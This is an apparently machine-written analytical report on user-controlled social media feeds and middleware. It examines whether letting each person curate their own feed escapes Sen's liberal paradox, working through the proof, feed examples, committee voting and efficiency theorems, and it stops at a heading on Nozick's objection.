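# Personal feed choices, their effects on other people, and Sen's liberal paradox

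## Feeds, curation choices and the vocabulary of social choice

A feed is the ordered list of posts, videos or articles that an online service shows to one person, such as the home screen of Facebook or the front page of YouTube. Feeds differ from person to person. Software does most of the ordering, and people disagree about how it should do so. Some want news near the top, while others want none. Some want strict filters on insults or nudity, which others find intrusive. One proposal is to give up on a common answer and let each person alone decide how their own feed works. This report calls that arrangement user sovereignty. A curation choice is any setting through which a person shapes their feed: a ranking algorithm, a filter, a follow, a mute, a block or a subscription to somebody's list.

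Social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how the preferences of many people can yield one outcome, gives some reason to doubt that the proposal avoids collective decisions altogether. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that, if people may hold any preferences at all, no rule can both give two people the final say over one personal matter each and always respect unanimous preferences. Whether this liberal paradox applies to feeds depends on how feeds work and on how one person's feed concerns other people.

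### How a service builds a feed

Most platforms keep their algorithms private, but their general design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces it together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The software, called a recommender system, starts with every item it could show. Moderation filters remove posts that are illegal or break the platform's policies, or mark them for a lower position. The system then narrows the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 candidates. In feeds made up mainly of followed accounts, the candidates are mostly those accounts' recent posts. In other feeds, a small, fast model selects candidates by roughly predicting what the person might like.

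Ranking comes next. For each candidate, models trained on records of past behaviour estimate how likely this person is to like the post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system combines the estimates into a score, which in simplified form is

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + adjustments

where Pr stands for a predicted probability, the w's are weights, and the adjustments include penalties for posts that probably come from low-quality news sites or advertising farms. A last pass reshuffles the top of the list for variety, so that one author or one news story does not fill the screen.

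The weights can change which post comes first. Suppose that a person has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 5%. If a like and a comment count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A comes first. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.29, so B comes first, even though the person and the posts are the same. Somebody has to judge how much a comment is worth, and on most platforms the company does.

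The For You feed now in use on X (formerly Twitter) follows the same pattern. According to the documentation of its code, xAI's *X Algorithm* (2026), the feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learning search finds elsewhere on the platform. A single model, adapted from xAI's Grok-1 language model, then ranks the mixture.

Users can intervene at several points, though mostly weakly. Following an account adds its posts to the pool of candidates, and muting it removes them. Pressing "See Fewer Posts Like This" on Instagram signals disapproval, which the ranking formula can weight negatively. Some platforms let users replace the ranking with a list of posts, newest first. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) observe in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* that, beyond such steps, users have little control in advance over what they get and must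 rely on the platform to infer what they dislike.

In Thorburn and colleagues' description, platforms typically run moderation once, with the same result for all users, and personalize only the later steps. An ordinary feed therefore already combines a decision that applies to everyone with decisions tailored to one person. The argument over user sovereignty is largely about how much to move from the common part to the personal part, and who should control the personal part.

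### Middleware and the case for letting each person choose

The most developed proposal for user sovereignty is called middleware, third-party software that ranks, filters or labels a platform's content on the user's behalf. Examples include a fact-checking service that adds labels to posts, a choice among several news feeds on Facebook, or a filter that moves sustainable products up in Amazon's search results. The general idea is older than social media. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure (2025) cites as an early example Pretty Good Privacy, a program released in 1991 that let people encrypt their e-mail whether or not their providers wanted to support it.

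For social media, the idea became prominent with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, published in 2020. Stanford's Program on Democracy and the Internet had convened the group that January to study the power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama led it. In an interview with ProMarket (2020), he described versions ranging from the lightest, in which an outside firm only tags certain posts as disputed, to the most radical, in which the platform becomes a "dumb pipe" and the outside firm ranks the posts and provides the screen on which the user reads them. Fukuyama expected platforms to fight the radical version, and he doubted that a market would develop on its own. He thought the law would have to make platforms open their systems and share advertising revenue.

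Fukuyama argues that a platform large enough to sway millions of citizens is dangerous even when its present managers behave well, because a later owner may not. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* quotes him as denying that large corporations have either the capacity or the legitimacy to decide which information to amplify or suppress. He did not want to give that power to a government either. In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), he considered the usual alternatives (breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users move their data elsewhere, and stricter privacy law) and judged each inadequate.

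Another argument for middleware starts from disagreement, and is closer to the concerns of social choice theory. Hogg and colleagues develop it in a report that grew out of a symposium in April 2024. Communities differ widely in how much nudity, gore, hate speech or rumour they will tolerate. Any single policy that a platform applies to all of them will therefore anger some, and this is the source of much of the complaint about bias and censorship. With middleware, a user could subscribe to a feed from the *New York Times*, Fox News or a local church, or switch between several, and nobody would have to establish which of them is right. The social network Bluesky already offers custom feeds of this general kind.

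The case for this is serious, since much of the quarrel over ranking does look like a quarrel over taste, and it seems wasteful to fight over a shared ranking when people could each choose their own. Its advocates do not claim that separate choices settle everything, however. Hogg and colleagues expect centralized platforms to go on removing illegal and threatening material for everyone. They also consider minimum standards for middleware providers, for instance on whether a ranking connects people across political divides. They admit that it is unclear who should set such standards, and suggest public deliberation for the most contested ones. The scheme therefore still involves collective decisions about the limits within which people choose their feeds.

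Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, supports middleware but lists four problems to solve before it can work: whether outside firms can process so much data, how everyone gets paid, who bears the cost of curation, and what happens to the private data of a user's friends. An outside firm that fully replaced the ranking on X would have to select from perhaps 500 million new posts a day, by the estimate that Hogg and colleagues use. Reordering the small batch that the platform has already picked for a user is far easier, but the platform still decides which posts are in the batch. Hogg and colleagues also concede that most people may never look for a provider.

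### The terms of social choice

Four terms from economics make it possible to say more exactly what user sovereignty does.

A *social state* is a complete description of a possible outcome, here including what every person's feed shows. If Ruth and Tom are the only users and each feed either contains election posts or does not, there are four social states, one of which is "Ruth's feed has election posts and Tom's has none". With twenty users there are more than a million. Ruth's curation choice rules out the social states in which her feed looks different, but it never picks out a single state by itself.

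An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or choices into one social state or one ranking of social states. A platform would be using one if it asked all its users to vote on a ranking algorithm and then imposed the winner on everybody. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, distinguishes a "social choice function", which yields a single winner, from a "social welfare function", which yields a complete ranking of the alternatives.

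Majority voting is the familiar example, and it can fail in a well-known way. Let three users vote on whether everyone's feed should put the newest posts first, the most popular posts first, or friends' posts first:

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | newest | popular | friends |
| Tom | popular | friends | newest |
| Ines | friends | newest | popular |

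Ruth and Ines prefer newest to popular, Ruth and Tom prefer popular to friends, and Tom and Ines prefer friends to newest. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever ranking the platform imposes, two of the three users would prefer the same alternative. If each user chooses separately, all three get their first choice. This illustrates the case for user sovereignty, which holds as long as none of the three minds what the others see and no one's choice changes what the others get.

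A social state is *Pareto efficient*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, when no available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. If Ruth would like cycling posts in her feed and adding them would make nobody worse off, a state without them is inefficient. An efficient state may still be unfair, or give people what they want when it is bad for them. Whether a state is efficient also depends on which preferences count. If Tom hates the thought of Ruth reading about cycling, and his dislike counts, adding the posts makes him worse off and is no longer an improvement in Pareto's sense.

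An *externality* is an effect of one person's choice on someone who had no say in it. Suppose Ruth subscribes to a middleware service on a network where only friends can see each other's posts. The service may need to receive her friend Tom's posts to rank her feed, although Tom never agreed to share them with that company.

### Two ways in which one person's feed can matter to another

Tom's dislike of Ruth's cycling posts and the leak of his private posts both give him a reason to object to one of Ruth's choices. These complaints are quite different, but discussions of personalized feeds often fail to distinguish them.

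Tom has a *nosy preference* (also called "meddlesome" in the older literature) if he cares about what Ruth sees or does in itself. The term need not imply a vice, since a parent who hopes that a grown child will stop watching gambling videos has a nosy preference too. There is a *material externality* if Ruth's choice changes what Tom sees, faces or can know, whatever he thinks of it. We can tell the two apart because a material externality would still affect Tom if he had no opinion about Ruth's feed, while a nosy preference would lead him to object even if everything he sees and faces stayed the same.

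Some cases pass both tests. *Aggregation* defines nosy preferences broadly, as caring about outcomes that affect others, and gives the example of not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb. A person might hold that preference out of disapproval, but more likely they fear that a bomb could harm them. Classifying the case only as nosiness would make a worry about safety look like mere interference.

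Sen's theorem mainly concerns nosy preferences. The conflict arises because people care how others settle their own personal matters, and it would arise even if no one's choice materially affected anyone else. Most criticism of personalized feeds is not about such preferences. Hogg and colleagues, who favour middleware, raise three typical objections, none of which depends on anyone disapproving of another person's taste. They worry that people who select congenial sources will lose the shared information that democratic debate needs. They note that hiding harassment from its target does little good while everyone else can still see it. They also warn that people may censor themselves for fear of landing on a shared blocklist, which leaves less to read even for those who never subscribed to the list.

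Fukuyama's exchanges with his critics show why it helps to keep the two apart. In the ProMarket interview, he said many people had objected that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory would simply choose a QAnon filter, and he agreed that this was likely. He replied that people have a right to say and hear what they want, which is a good answer to someone who merely dislikes what QAnon followers read, but a weaker one to someone who fears what those readers will do next. To address that fear, he offered only the hope that the theories would stay in a small corner of the internet instead of reaching tens of millions of people, and whether they would is a question of fact. In *The Future of Big Tech*, he answered critics who thought middleware might intensify toxic content by arguing that neither public nor private power could legitimately suppress the hazard. He may be right, but that principle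 can't be used to judge how large the hazard is.

Settling disagreement about feeds by letting each person decide raises three questions. Is user sovereignty an aggregation rule, subject to the limits Sen's theorem places on such rules, or does it avoid those limits by leaving nothing to aggregate? How large are the measured effects of one person's curation choices on other people? And what do the answers imply for AI? Hogg and colleagues already expect software agents to act for individual users much as middleware would, and some people propose aligning each system with its own user and leaving the rest to choice.

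## Sen's theorem, its proof, and an example with two feeds

Ruth, Tom and Ines could not agree on one ranking for everybody, but each got their first choice once they chose separately. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from a similar thought, the common objection that majority rule is illiberal. In Sen's examples, society should let you have pink walls if you want them, even when most people would rather see them white, and should leave you free to sleep on your back or your belly.

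Personal freedom can conflict with collective preference even if a society drops majority rule to keep the majority out of personal matters. Suppose collective preference prevails only when every member, including the person whose walls are in question, prefers one outcome to another. Hardly anyone would call that principle oppressive, but Sen proved that it conflicts with even a very small amount of personal freedom.

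### The conditions

The theorem is about aggregation rules that yield a ranking of the social states. Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, set out what Sen asks of such a rule:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule must work whatever rankings people hold, provided that each person's ranking covers every pair of states and is transitive (someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z).
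- *The Pareto principle.* If everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states. Whichever state of the pair that person prefers, society ranks it higher, whatever anyone else thinks.
- *No cycles.* Society never ranks x above y, y above z and z above x, and it never goes round a longer loop of the same kind.

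With three or more social states, no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

As in the three users' vote on how to order everyone's feed, a cycle would leave society without a best state.

Minimal liberalism is a weak condition. Ruth could satisfy her part of it by being decisive only over whether election posts appear in her feed while everything else stays the same. The condition requires two decisive people because a rule can easily accommodate one by adopting that person's whole ranking as society's. Such a rule would be a dictatorship, but it would respect every unanimous preference and never produce a cycle.

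Zamora Bonilla points out in *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (Mapping Ignorance) that the proof assumes nothing about the content, number or extent of people's rights. The theorem would still hold if the pairs concerned nothing personal, for example if Ruth had the final say over a tax rate and Tom over a bus timetable. Zamora Bonilla also warns against taking the phrase "social preference" too literally here. Society may rank Ruth's choice higher even if most people dislike it, because society has agreed to leave the question to her.

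### The proof

Minimal liberalism doesn't specify which pairs of alternatives people control, so the proof has to cover every possibility. In each case we can choose preferences that are difficult for the rule, because unrestricted domain requires it to work for all preferences. Let Ruth and Tom be the two decisive people.

Suppose Ruth and Tom both control the same pair of states, x and y. If Ruth prefers x and Tom prefers y, society has to rank each state above the other, which is a contradiction.

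Now let their pairs share one state, so that Ruth is decisive over x and y, and Tom over y and z. Ruth ranks the states z, x, y, from best to worst. Tom ranks them y, z, x. Everyone else, if there is anyone else, prefers z to x. Then:

1. Ruth prefers x to y, so society ranks x above y.
2. Tom prefers y to z, so society ranks y above z.
3. Everyone prefers z to x, so society ranks z above x.

This is a cycle.

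Finally, let the pairs have no state in common, so that Ruth is decisive over x and y, and Tom over z and w. Ruth ranks the states w, x, y, z, and Tom ranks them y, z, w, x. Everyone else prefers w to x and y to z. Then:

1. Ruth prefers x to y, so society ranks x above y.
2. Everyone prefers y to z, so society ranks y above z.
3. Tom prefers z to w, so society ranks z above w.
4. Everyone prefers w to x, so society ranks w above x.

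This is a cycle again, and since two pairs must either coincide, share one state or share none, the proof is complete.

Society's ranking can go round in a circle even when nobody's own ranking does. Saari and Petron trace the circle to information that the rule doesn't use. Take the case in which the two pairs share the state y. Ruth prefers z to y, which makes her ranking coherent, but the rule never uses this preference because Tom controls that pair. If she preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, her preferences would be circular, yet the rule would use exactly the same information about her. The same goes for Tom, whose opinion on x and y is not used. The rule therefore treats two people with coherent rankings the same as two people with circular preferences. Saari had earlier proved that every example of Sen's theorem that rests on rights and unanimity has this structure.

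This is a good account of where the cycle comes from, but it doesn't offer an easy fix, because giving Ruth a right over her pair means disregarding Tom's opinion about it.

### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a book

Sen's own example was a dispute over who should read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel at the centre of a British obscenity trial in 1960. Parikh (2025) retells the story in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, with a planner who must give the book to Prude, give it to Lewd, or dispose of it unread.

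| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book is indecent and would prefer that nobody read it. If somebody has to read it, Prude would rather read it in disgust than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, but would get even more pleasure if Prude had to read it.

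The planner wants to respect each person's right to decide whether to read the book. Lewd would rather read it than have it go unread, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather leave it unread, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Based on these two rankings, the planner gives the book to Lewd. But both of them would prefer that Prude read it, so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it", and the three rankings form a cycle. Both rights involve the state where nobody reads the book, so this is an instance of the proof for pairs that share a state.

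Parikh points out that in the story, at most one of the two can read the book, so their choices are not independent. If Prude takes the copy, Lewd cannot have it. A reader might suspect that the paradox would disappear if each had their own copy. An example with feeds can test this, because a service can show the same clip to any number of people.

### Two feeds and one clip

Suppose a service has only two users, Ann and Ben, and can show each of them the same clip, a recorded sermon. The social state is (a,b), where a is 1 if Ann sees the clip and 0 if she does not, and b is defined the same way for Ben. All four combinations are possible.

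Ann thinks the preacher is a fraud and would like nobody to watch him. If one of them must, she would rather watch him herself than have Ben, who admires him, do so. She ranks the states, from best to worst, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1). Ben would like them both to watch. If only one of them does, he would rather it were Ann, because he thinks she needs it more. He ranks the states (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0).

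Ann and Ben each control their own feed. Ann prefers not to see the clip whatever Ben's feed contains, so she filters it out. Ben prefers to see it whatever Ann's feed contains, so he lets it in. The result is (0,1), yet both prefer (1,0), in which Ann watches the clip, a sermon she despises, and Ben misses it, although he would enjoy it.

Four states make six pairs, and we can go through all of them:

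| Pair | What settles it | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,0) | Ann's right, since only her feed differs | (0,0) |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | Ann's right | (0,1) |
| (0,0) and (0,1) | Ben's right, since only his feed differs | (0,1) |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | Ben's right | (1,1) |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | the Pareto principle, since both agree | (1,0) |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | nothing, since neither has a right and they disagree | open |

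The cycle now takes three steps:

1. Between (0,1) and (1,1), only Ann's feed differs. She would rather not see the clip, so society ranks (0,1) above (1,1).
2. Between (1,1) and (1,0), only Ben's feed differs. He would rather see it, so society ranks (1,1) above (1,0).
3. Between (1,0) and (0,1), both feeds differ, and neither person has the final say. Both prefer (1,0), so society ranks (1,0) above (0,1), where the circle began.

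The shortage of copies therefore did not cause the cycle. The cycle also does not require Ann and Ben to have full control of their feeds, because each of them needs to control the choice between only one pair of states.

A second cycle runs through (0,0). Ben's right puts (0,1) above (0,0), Ann's right puts (0,0) above (1,0), and their shared preference again puts (1,0) above (0,1). Only the unanimous judgement appears in both cycles. If society sets it aside, everything else fits into a consistent order with (0,1) at the top and (1,0) at the bottom. The state that both of them prefer to the actual outcome comes last in that order because each person's feed in it is the opposite of what that person would choose. If society keeps the unanimous judgement, it has to overrule at least one right in each cycle. Saari and Petron derive the same two cycles from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in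 which two people who each do what suits them best end up worse off than if both had held back.

### What the theorem assumes and how far it reaches

Sen's theorem resembles an older and more famous one by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* summarizes Arrow's theorem as showing that no method of combining the preferences of two or more people over three or more alternatives satisfies five plausible axioms. Critics have asked whether all five are as reasonable as they look, but Sen's result doesn't depend on two of the axioms they question most often.

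Sen required only that the social ranking contain no cycles, which is easier to achieve than the transitivity Arrow required. For example, if a society ranks x above y and y above z but ranks x and z as tied, its ranking is not transitive, but it can still choose x because no option ranks higher. This weaker requirement helps with some of the difficulties in Arrow's framework, but it doesn't help Ann and Ben, because the social ranking in their case contains a cycle.

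Arrow also required "independence of irrelevant alternatives": society's ranking of two states may depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition because it gives each state points according to its place in each person's full ranking. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place, (1,0) gets 4 points from Ann and Ben together, (0,0) and (1,1) get 3 each, and (0,1) gets 2. There is no cycle, and the result respects their one shared preference, but it reverses all four of the judgements that were supposed to be Ann's or Ben's alone. A rule that uses more information can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but it must still break one of Sen's conditions for some set of preferences.

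Sen's theorem is hard to evade because it makes few assumptions, but its conclusion is also limited. Pressler (1987), in *Rights and Social Choice*, says that there are *possible* situations in which a rule will violate either the rights or the Pareto principle. Most situations may be nothing like that. If Ann and Ben each cared only about their own feed, letting each of them control it would give both what they want.

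Nosy preferences alone do not produce the paradox. Suppose Ben changes his mind about one pair and, if only one of them can see the sermon, would now rather see it himself. He then ranks the states (1,1), (0,1), (1,0), (0,0). He still wants Ann to watch, and she still wants him not to. But they no longer agree on any pair, so the Pareto principle ranks none, and both cycles disappear. In the original example, each cares more about the other's feed than about their own. Ann would endure the sermon to keep it from Ben, and Ben would give it up so that Ann would see it. People can disapprove of what others watch without being willing to accept a worse feed of their own to change it.

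The paradox can also arise from preferences that aren't censorious. Zamora Bonilla retells an example by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which Alice would most like to marry Bob, would settle for Charlie, and least wants to stay single. Bob would most like everyone to stay single, but he would rather marry Alice than see her marry Charlie. His motive is jealousy, which most people would find easy to understand, and not prudishness. Charlie is indifferent. Alice may choose Charlie over staying single, and Bob may refuse Alice, so Alice marries Charlie. Yet Alice and Bob would both have preferred to marry each other. Sen's version of the Pareto principle does not quite apply here, because it requires everyone to have a strict preference and Charlie has none. A slightly stronger version does apply, and Sen's would too if Charlie slightly preferred to stay single.

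The theorem rules out a social ranking that endorses both every choice Ann and Ben make about their own feeds and every preference they share. Personal liberty is still possible, and Ann and Ben can each control their own feed. Saari and Petron remark that people make personal decisions every day, usually without any trouble for society.

### Why Sen doubted the Pareto principle

The theorem leaves open which condition to give up. Sen wrote that someone who takes the Pareto principle seriously has trouble holding even mild liberal values consistently, and that someone with liberal values may have to abandon the principle. But he mainly took the theorem as a criticism of the Pareto principle, which economists had thought of as an expression of individual liberty. He argued that, with more than two alternatives, it could have "deeply illiberal" consequences.

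If (1,0) and (0,1) were the only available states, following Ann and Ben's shared preference would override nobody's right. The conflict arises because (0,0) and (1,1) are also available, and each differs from (1,0) and from (0,1) in only one person's feed.

This example gives good grounds for Sen's reading. Ann and Ben both rank (1,0) above (0,1), but Ann does so to keep the sermon from an admirer and Ben does so to get it to a sceptic. Neither would choose (1,0) based on their own viewing alone. The Pareto principle depends only on whether their rankings agree, so applying it makes two attempts to control someone else's feed a reason to override what each person wants for their own. Rights exist partly to block such attempts, and it would be strange if they stopped protecting people whenever two attempts happened to favour the same outcome.

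Defenders of the Pareto principle can answer that Ann and Ben would both be more satisfied with (1,0), by their own standards, and that if nobody else is affected, society has no one on whose behalf to object. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, notes that economists who evaluate laws normally assume that any reasonable notion of social welfare must conform to the Pareto principle, and uses Sen's result to argue against that assumption. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell draw the opposite lesson, that a principle of fairness which can leave everyone worse off is a bad principle. Much depends on whether we take preferences at face value or consider what they are about. If we consider what they are about, we can discount Ann's wish to control what Ben hears, but then somebody has to judge which preferences should count.

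Sen's argument is much weaker when the preferences are not merely nosy. Suppose we replace the sermon with a video that reveals where Ann lives. Ann could have the same ranking as before, since she would rather watch the video herself than have Ben watch it. Ben could also have the same ranking, if he is curious but thinks that Ann, above all, ought to know about the video. The cycle would be identical, but Ann's objection would now concern her safety, and it would be much less obvious that Ben's viewing was his own business. Parikh makes a similar point about Sen's example of sleeping positions. If a man snores only on his back, the wife who lies beside him has more than a meddlesome interest in how he sleeps.

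Saari and Petron go further and argue that Sen's cycles generally involve victims. In their terms, Ann's choice between two states imposes a "strong negative externality" on Ben if he ranks them the opposite way, with at least one other state in between. In the three-step cycle, her choice of (0,1) over (1,1) imposes one on him, since he ranks (1,0) between them, and his choice of (1,1) over (1,0) imposes one on her. Saari and Petron claim that every member of society suffers such an externality in every cycle. They conclude that such a society is dysfunctional and that the rights of the people who suffer these externalities deserve more attention.

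This claim is correct for Ann and Ben, but it is too strong as a general statement. A third user who ranked the states (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), (0,0) would also prefer (1,0) to (0,1) and oppose both of those choices, but each by only one place. Even for Ann and Ben, the word "externality" can mislead. Saari and Petron's measure depends only on positions in a ranking, so Ann's distaste for a sermon and her fear of a stranger at the door would count the same. Rankings alone cannot show whether Ben's choice materially harms her.

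### When people describe the choice differently

So far, Ann and Ben have agreed about what the four states are and differed only in how much they like them. Chung (2018), in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*, drops that assumption. People with different views of the world may see the same situation as different things, which philosophers call "perspectival diversity". Chung adds this to Sen's framework by making the rule take in each person's perspective, meaning how they perceive each social alternative, as well as their preferences.

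Chung's results suggest that this richer description can make the paradox worse. As perspectives become more diverse, a society can quickly lose the ability to make any viable choice consistent with the rights it has assigned. People may all accept that everyone has a private sphere and still disagree irreconcilably about what belongs in it. According to Zamora Bonilla, some people had hoped that the richer description would soften the paradox, because two people who seem to clash over a state might be thinking of different things.

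People can easily disagree in this way about feeds. Suppose that Ann wants to mute Ben. She thinks the decision is hers because the states with and without the mute differ only in what her own feed contains. Ben thinks the same two states differ in whether he can speak to her, which he regards as his own affair. If society made each person decisive over whatever looks personal to that person, Ann and Ben would both be decisive over this pair. Since they want opposite things, this would be a contradiction even without the Pareto principle. A service can avoid it by declaring that muting is always up to the person who mutes, and most people would probably support that. But the service would then have decided what counts as personal for both of them, even though Ben disagrees.

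## Whether letting each user decide is itself an aggregation rule

Suppose a service settles the quarrel over muting by giving each user sole control over every setting that changes what their own feed shows. Ann then decides what her feed shows, whatever Ben thinks it does to him. We could call this a voting system in which Ann has the only vote on some questions and Ben has the only vote on others, or we could call it a decision not to vote. It seems to matter which description is right, because a theorem about rules for collective choice can hardly count against an arrangement that isn't such a rule.

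### Committees with one member

We can see why user sovereignty might count as a rule by splitting the social state into yes-or-no issues of the form "post k appears in user i's feed". With n users and K posts, there are n × K issues, and the answers together determine what every feed contains.

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, describe a family of procedures for problems like this, in which voters choose a subset from a list of objects. Each procedure specifies the winning coalitions for each object, which are the groups of voters whose support is enough to include it. These coalitions may differ from object to object, and a winning coalition still wins if more people join it. Each voter names the objects they want, and an object is included if the people who named it form a winning coalition.

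Several ways of running a platform fit this description:

| Arrangement | Whose support gets a post into Ann's feed |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | any group of more than half the users |
| User sovereignty | any group that includes Ann |
| Accounts that must approve their followers | any group that includes both Ann and the post's author |
| Rule by one person | any group that includes that person |

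Under user sovereignty, every user could fill in a ballot about Ann's feed, but only Ann's ballot would count. Described this way, user sovereignty and majority rule are the same kind of procedure and differ only in whose ballots count on each issue.

The model simplifies feeds, which have an order as well as contents. Voting by committees also assumes that every combination of answers is possible, but a person who reads thirty posts a day can't add one without dropping another. The method therefore suits filters and mutes better than it suits deciding which posts appear first.

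### Why honest choices pay

Barberà and colleagues proved a result about people with separable preferences. Stanford University's chapter explains separability as follows: whether you want to add an object to a bundle doesn't depend on what the bundle already contains. If everyone's preferences are like this, nobody can get a better result from voting by committees by misreporting what they want. No other procedures have this property, provided that every combination of objects wins under some set of votes. (The name for this last condition is "voter sovereignty", which has nothing to do with user sovereignty.)

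Ann can't do better by answering dishonestly. On any one issue, with everyone else's answers held fixed, she loses nothing by being honest if her answer makes no difference. If it does make a difference, a yes includes the post and a no excludes it, so an honest answer gets her the outcome she prefers on that issue. Her answer doesn't affect the other issues, and because her preferences are separable, what she wants on this issue doesn't depend on how the others are decided.

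Other rules lack this property. The Borda count picked (1,0) when Ann and Ben ranked the states honestly. If Ann falsely claims to care more about her own feed than about Ben's, and reports the ranking (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), all four states get 3 points. If the service breaks ties in favour of showing the clip to fewer people, Ann gets (0,0), her favourite. Her lie works because the Borda count depends on how she weighs one feed against the other. Voting by committees doesn't use that information, so she can't gain by lying about it.

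Le Breton and Arunava Sen (not Amartya Sen) show in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability* (1999) that this pattern is general. If preferences are strict and separable, and the range of possible preferences is rich enough, a rule that never rewards lying must consist of a separate rule for each issue.

Separability is a restriction, but user sovereignty needs less of it than majority rule does. Ruth may want a fact-check in her feed only if the rumour it corrects is there too. If she controls both settings, she can choose the combination she likes best. If all users vote on each post separately, she has to guess whether the rumour will get in before she knows how to vote on the fact-check. Under user sovereignty, she has to guess only when what she wants in her own feed depends on what is in other people's, for example if she wants to watch a series only if Tom is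 watching it.

### Why everyone may still prefer something else

A service that has no information about how people weigh one feed against another can miss an outcome they would all prefer. Ann and Ben have separable preferences, meaning that what each wants for one feed doesn't depend on what is in the other, yet their honest answers lead to (0,1) when both would prefer (1,0). The service records that Ann doesn't want the clip, but not that she would put up with it if Ben went without.

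One might hope that some cleverer way of settling each issue separately would avoid this. An impossibility theorem by Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, rules that out in almost every case. They published a later version as *Only a dictatorship is efficient* (2010). The theorem is about elections that fill several seats at once, under these conditions:

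- Voters have strict, separable preferences over complete results, and the rule must give a Pareto efficient result whatever those preferences are.
- The winner of each seat depends only on how voters rank the candidates for that seat.
- Each seat has at least two candidates.
- There are at least three seats, or there are at least two seats and one of them has at least three candidates.

The only rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one and the same voter gets their first choice for every seat.

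The theorem applies to feeds because we can treat a yes-or-no issue as a seat with two candidates, "in" and "out". Benoît and Kornhauser do the same for referendums. Their framework also covers elections in which different citizens vote on different seats. User sovereignty is an extreme case in which each user has complete control over some seats, but it isn't a dictatorship in the theorem's sense unless there is only one user.

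The theorem doesn't cover Ann and Ben's example, which has only two issues with two options each. Benoît and Kornhauser point out that majority voting by an odd number of voters, three or more, is always efficient in such a case. The majorities on the two issues must share at least one voter, who gets their favourite result, so no alternative could make that voter better off. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, show that this is the only rule treating all voters alike that guarantees efficiency, and that it does so only when there are exactly two proposals. Adding either a third user with their own feed or a second clip is enough for the general theorem to apply.

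With three users the loss can be severe. Suppose three students can each let a post with leaked exam answers into their feed. A student gains 1 point by seeing it but, because grades are relative, loses 2 points for each classmate who sees it. Every student lets it in, and each ends up with 1 − 4 = −3 points. If all three had filtered it out, each would have 0. Of the eight possible states, the only one worse for a given student is the one in which both classmates see the answers and that student doesn't.

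Majority voting can go wrong in much the same way. In a version of Benoît and Kornhauser's example, three users vote on whether a shared feed should include each of three kinds of post. Each user mildly likes two kinds and detests the third, and each detests a different one. Every kind is included by two votes to one, yet all three users would rather have none of them. In another of their examples, with two seats and three candidates for each, every voter ranks the winning pair seventh out of the nine possible pairs.

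Benoît and Kornhauser concede that strict inefficiency is unlikely in a large election. With thousands or millions of varied voters, almost every result is somebody's favourite, so no change could make everyone better off. They add that this reasoning fails when the number of possible results is enormous, as it is for an assembly with hundreds of seats. It also fails for feeds, since forty users each choosing whether to see a single post give about 1.1 trillion social states.

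The theorem shows that user sovereignty can be inefficient, but not how often it is. If all users cared more about their own feed than about everyone else's put together, user sovereignty would always be efficient, because any other outcome would change at least one person's feed from what they had chosen and leave them worse off.

### Private settings and public totals

There is another reason to see something collective in private settings. Let xᵢ be 1 if a certain post appears in user i's feed and 0 if it doesn't. Then the post's total reach is

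reach = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

This is the same sum that an election official would use to count votes for the post. If 300,000 of a million users filter out a news publisher, its posts can reach at most 700,000 people. A platform-wide vote on whether to carry the publisher would make that ceiling either a million or zero, while private settings allow anything in between. No user decides on the total, and each can change it by only one, but the publisher and everyone who cares how widely a story spreads have to live with it. (The sum treats each setting as affecting one feed only, although recommenders that learn from other users' data can make the effects wider.)

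Defenders of user sovereignty can answer that individual shoe purchases also add up to total sales, and shoemakers go bankrupt when the total is too low, but nobody thinks that shopping is a form of voting. This is a fair answer to the claim that any total must be a collective decision, but a less convincing reason to ignore the total. Most people are little affected by how many others own the same shoes, whereas the effect of a public health warning or a false rumour depends a great deal on how many people have seen it.

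### Nozick's objection

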